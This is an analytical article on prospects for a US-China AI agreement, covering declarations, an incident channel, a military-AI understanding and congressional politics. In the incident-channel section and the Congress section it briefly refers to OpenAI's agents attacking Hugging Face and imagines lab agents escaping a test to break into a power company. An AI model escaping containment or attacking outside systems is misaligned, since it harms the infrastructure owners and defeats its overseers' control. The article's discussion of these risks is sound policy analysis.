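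The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed in mid-November, follows the same approach. The National, an Emirati newspaper, describes it as a commitment to protect sensitive technology, critical infrastructure, supply chains, software and knowledge. It deals mainly with protecting AI from theft and sabotage, and much less with the harm AI could do to people. Better security would still help a future treaty, because no limit on training can hold for long if outsiders can steal the best models.

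Washington therefore offers its friends access and protection, but it offers nobody a say in what American labs may build.

### What China supports

In its official statements, China is much more favourable to an international institution. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported discussions at the UN about creating one. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

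None of this required China to open its labs to foreign inspectors. The 2023 initiative also condemned technological monopolies and coercive measures that cut countries off from AI, which was clearly aimed at American export controls. China gives up little by supporting a UN institution while it expects the United States to block one with real powers. It also refused to sign the September call or the Paris Call, though neither would have bound it, which suggests that it is wary of plans written by others.

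The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. In February 2025 China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit, but the United States and Britain refused.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed with each other

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington on 24 September. The White House then announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that neither side explained what would count as an incident or what each would have to tell the other.

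The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. Suppose agents from an American lab escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government, and a quick message from Washington could persuade them otherwise. No lab could give that assurance on its government's behalf. But the government has to learn of the break-in before it can send the message, and OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

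The channel also works only if the other side answers. China suspended several military channels with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon six months later, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting mentions this. In November 2024, both governments had put in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

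The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions, but "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or that one approves a plan and lets software choose the targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. Even a precise rule would govern armies and leave labs free to train whatever they liked.

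| | United States and China | Most concrete result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **September call** | Neither signed | A request to explore a new institution | Thresholds, an agency and a duty to join it |
| **Paris Call** | Neither signed at the launch | A planned public repository of test results | Risk limits, a timetable and sanctions |
| **Barbados appeal** | No known commitment | A one-year target for a framework | An agreed text, donors and inspectors |
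| **Dialogue and incident channel** | Both agreed | Meetings and a way to communicate | A definition of an incident and a duty to report one |
| **Shenzhen understanding** | Both agreed, according to Bessent | A principle about military decisions | A written text and a way to check |

None of the five limits what a lab may train, lets an inspector into a data centre or penalises a breach.

### Whether talks are a first step

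Optimists can point to how quickly the subject has moved up the agenda. Trump visited Beijing in May, and Fudan University (2026) credits the visit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two governments. The incident channel followed in September and the understanding on military decisions in November.

Cold War negotiations are somewhat encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. Their talks on limiting missiles began in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. But people remember these talks because they succeeded, which makes them weak evidence of how often talks lead to rules.

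Talks about autonomous weapons have gone much worse. Governments began discussing them in Geneva in 2014 and still have no treaty. Shortly before the Barbados summit, they extended the talks to 2028. American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but no regular series of meetings followed.

Pessimists think rivalry will keep the new talks symbolic. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted September's summit because it feared losing its lead. They expected more American restrictions regardless and thought these would only make China more self-sufficient. A government that believes this has little reason to trust an American offer to slow down together. Specialists were also divided about the May meeting. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin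 Wang called it "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

So far the evidence fits the pessimists' view somewhat better. Each step has dealt with accidents or military use, where the two governments can cooperate without slowing their labs. Neither has offered anything that would weaken its position in the race. Agreeing on what counts as an incident, or testing one model together, would be a better sign than another summit, because each side would have to reveal something.

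Even if the optimists are right, negotiation is slow compared with AI development. The missile talks took 30 months, and a lab can train a frontier model in four to six months. If an AI agreement took as long as the missile talks, labs could finish five generations of models before it was ready.

### What governments may be saying in private

Public statements are a poor guide to what leaders would accept in a negotiation. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey while his government denied making such a trade. Anyone relying on the official statements would have concluded that the United States had refused.

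Trump's attacks on "globalist regulation" could reflect a real limit on what he will accept, or they could be a message to American voters or an opening position in negotiations. But his government agreed to talks with China two days after he rejected international schemes at the UN. The Shenzhen understanding became public only because Bessent mentioned it in an interview, so there may be other understandings that haven't been disclosed.

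Official accounts sometimes leave large gaps. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* says that neither government's account of the May meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over technology and digital infrastructure, although both consider it vital. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two accounts and found that both sides claimed to have agreed on stability but meant different things by it. Similar ambiguity in an AI agreement would make it very hard to enforce, even though it would be easy to sign.

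Secrecy can also hide bad faith, as it did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Without inspections, the other side would have little reason to trust a private promise to slow down, and inspections on the necessary scale would be hard to keep secret for long.

### What could change in 2027

Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to use the position to broker a global AI agreement. By November his government was talking more modestly about advancing international standards and offering the expertise of its AI Security Institute. One advantage of the G20 over the September and Paris groups is that the United States and China both belong to it. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block a text.

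The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley will be in Geneva in June 2027, and the UN's second Global Dialogue is due the same year. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion of AI before. They may be useful allies for a British or UN proposal, but few have any influence over a frontier lab.

The new US Congress could matter more. Democrats won at least 250 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stricter AI rules. The table shows how many Republicans would have to join them if all Democrats voted together.

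| What Congress wants to do | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster (a delaying tactic) in the Senate | 60 senators | 4 |
| Override a presidential veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 11 senators and up to 40 representatives |
| Approve a treaty | 67 senators if all vote | 11 |

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably overcome a filibuster, since several Republican senators already want to regulate the labs. He thinks a veto would be much harder to override without another shock like the Hugging Face attack. Meanwhile, Congress could question the labs under oath, fund the government's AI testers through a budget that Trump would find hard to veto, and pass popular measures such as whistleblower protections.

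The United States could also tighten export controls on China, which Wiblin expects would strengthen the US position in any treaty negotiations. Chinese officials might instead take the tighter controls as proof that the United States wants to hold their country back.

Congress cannot make a treaty by itself. Even if 67 senators wanted one, Trump would have to negotiate it with other governments and then ratify it, and his term lasts until January 2029. He could instead make a deal with China without asking the Senate, but a later president could leave it as easily as Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.
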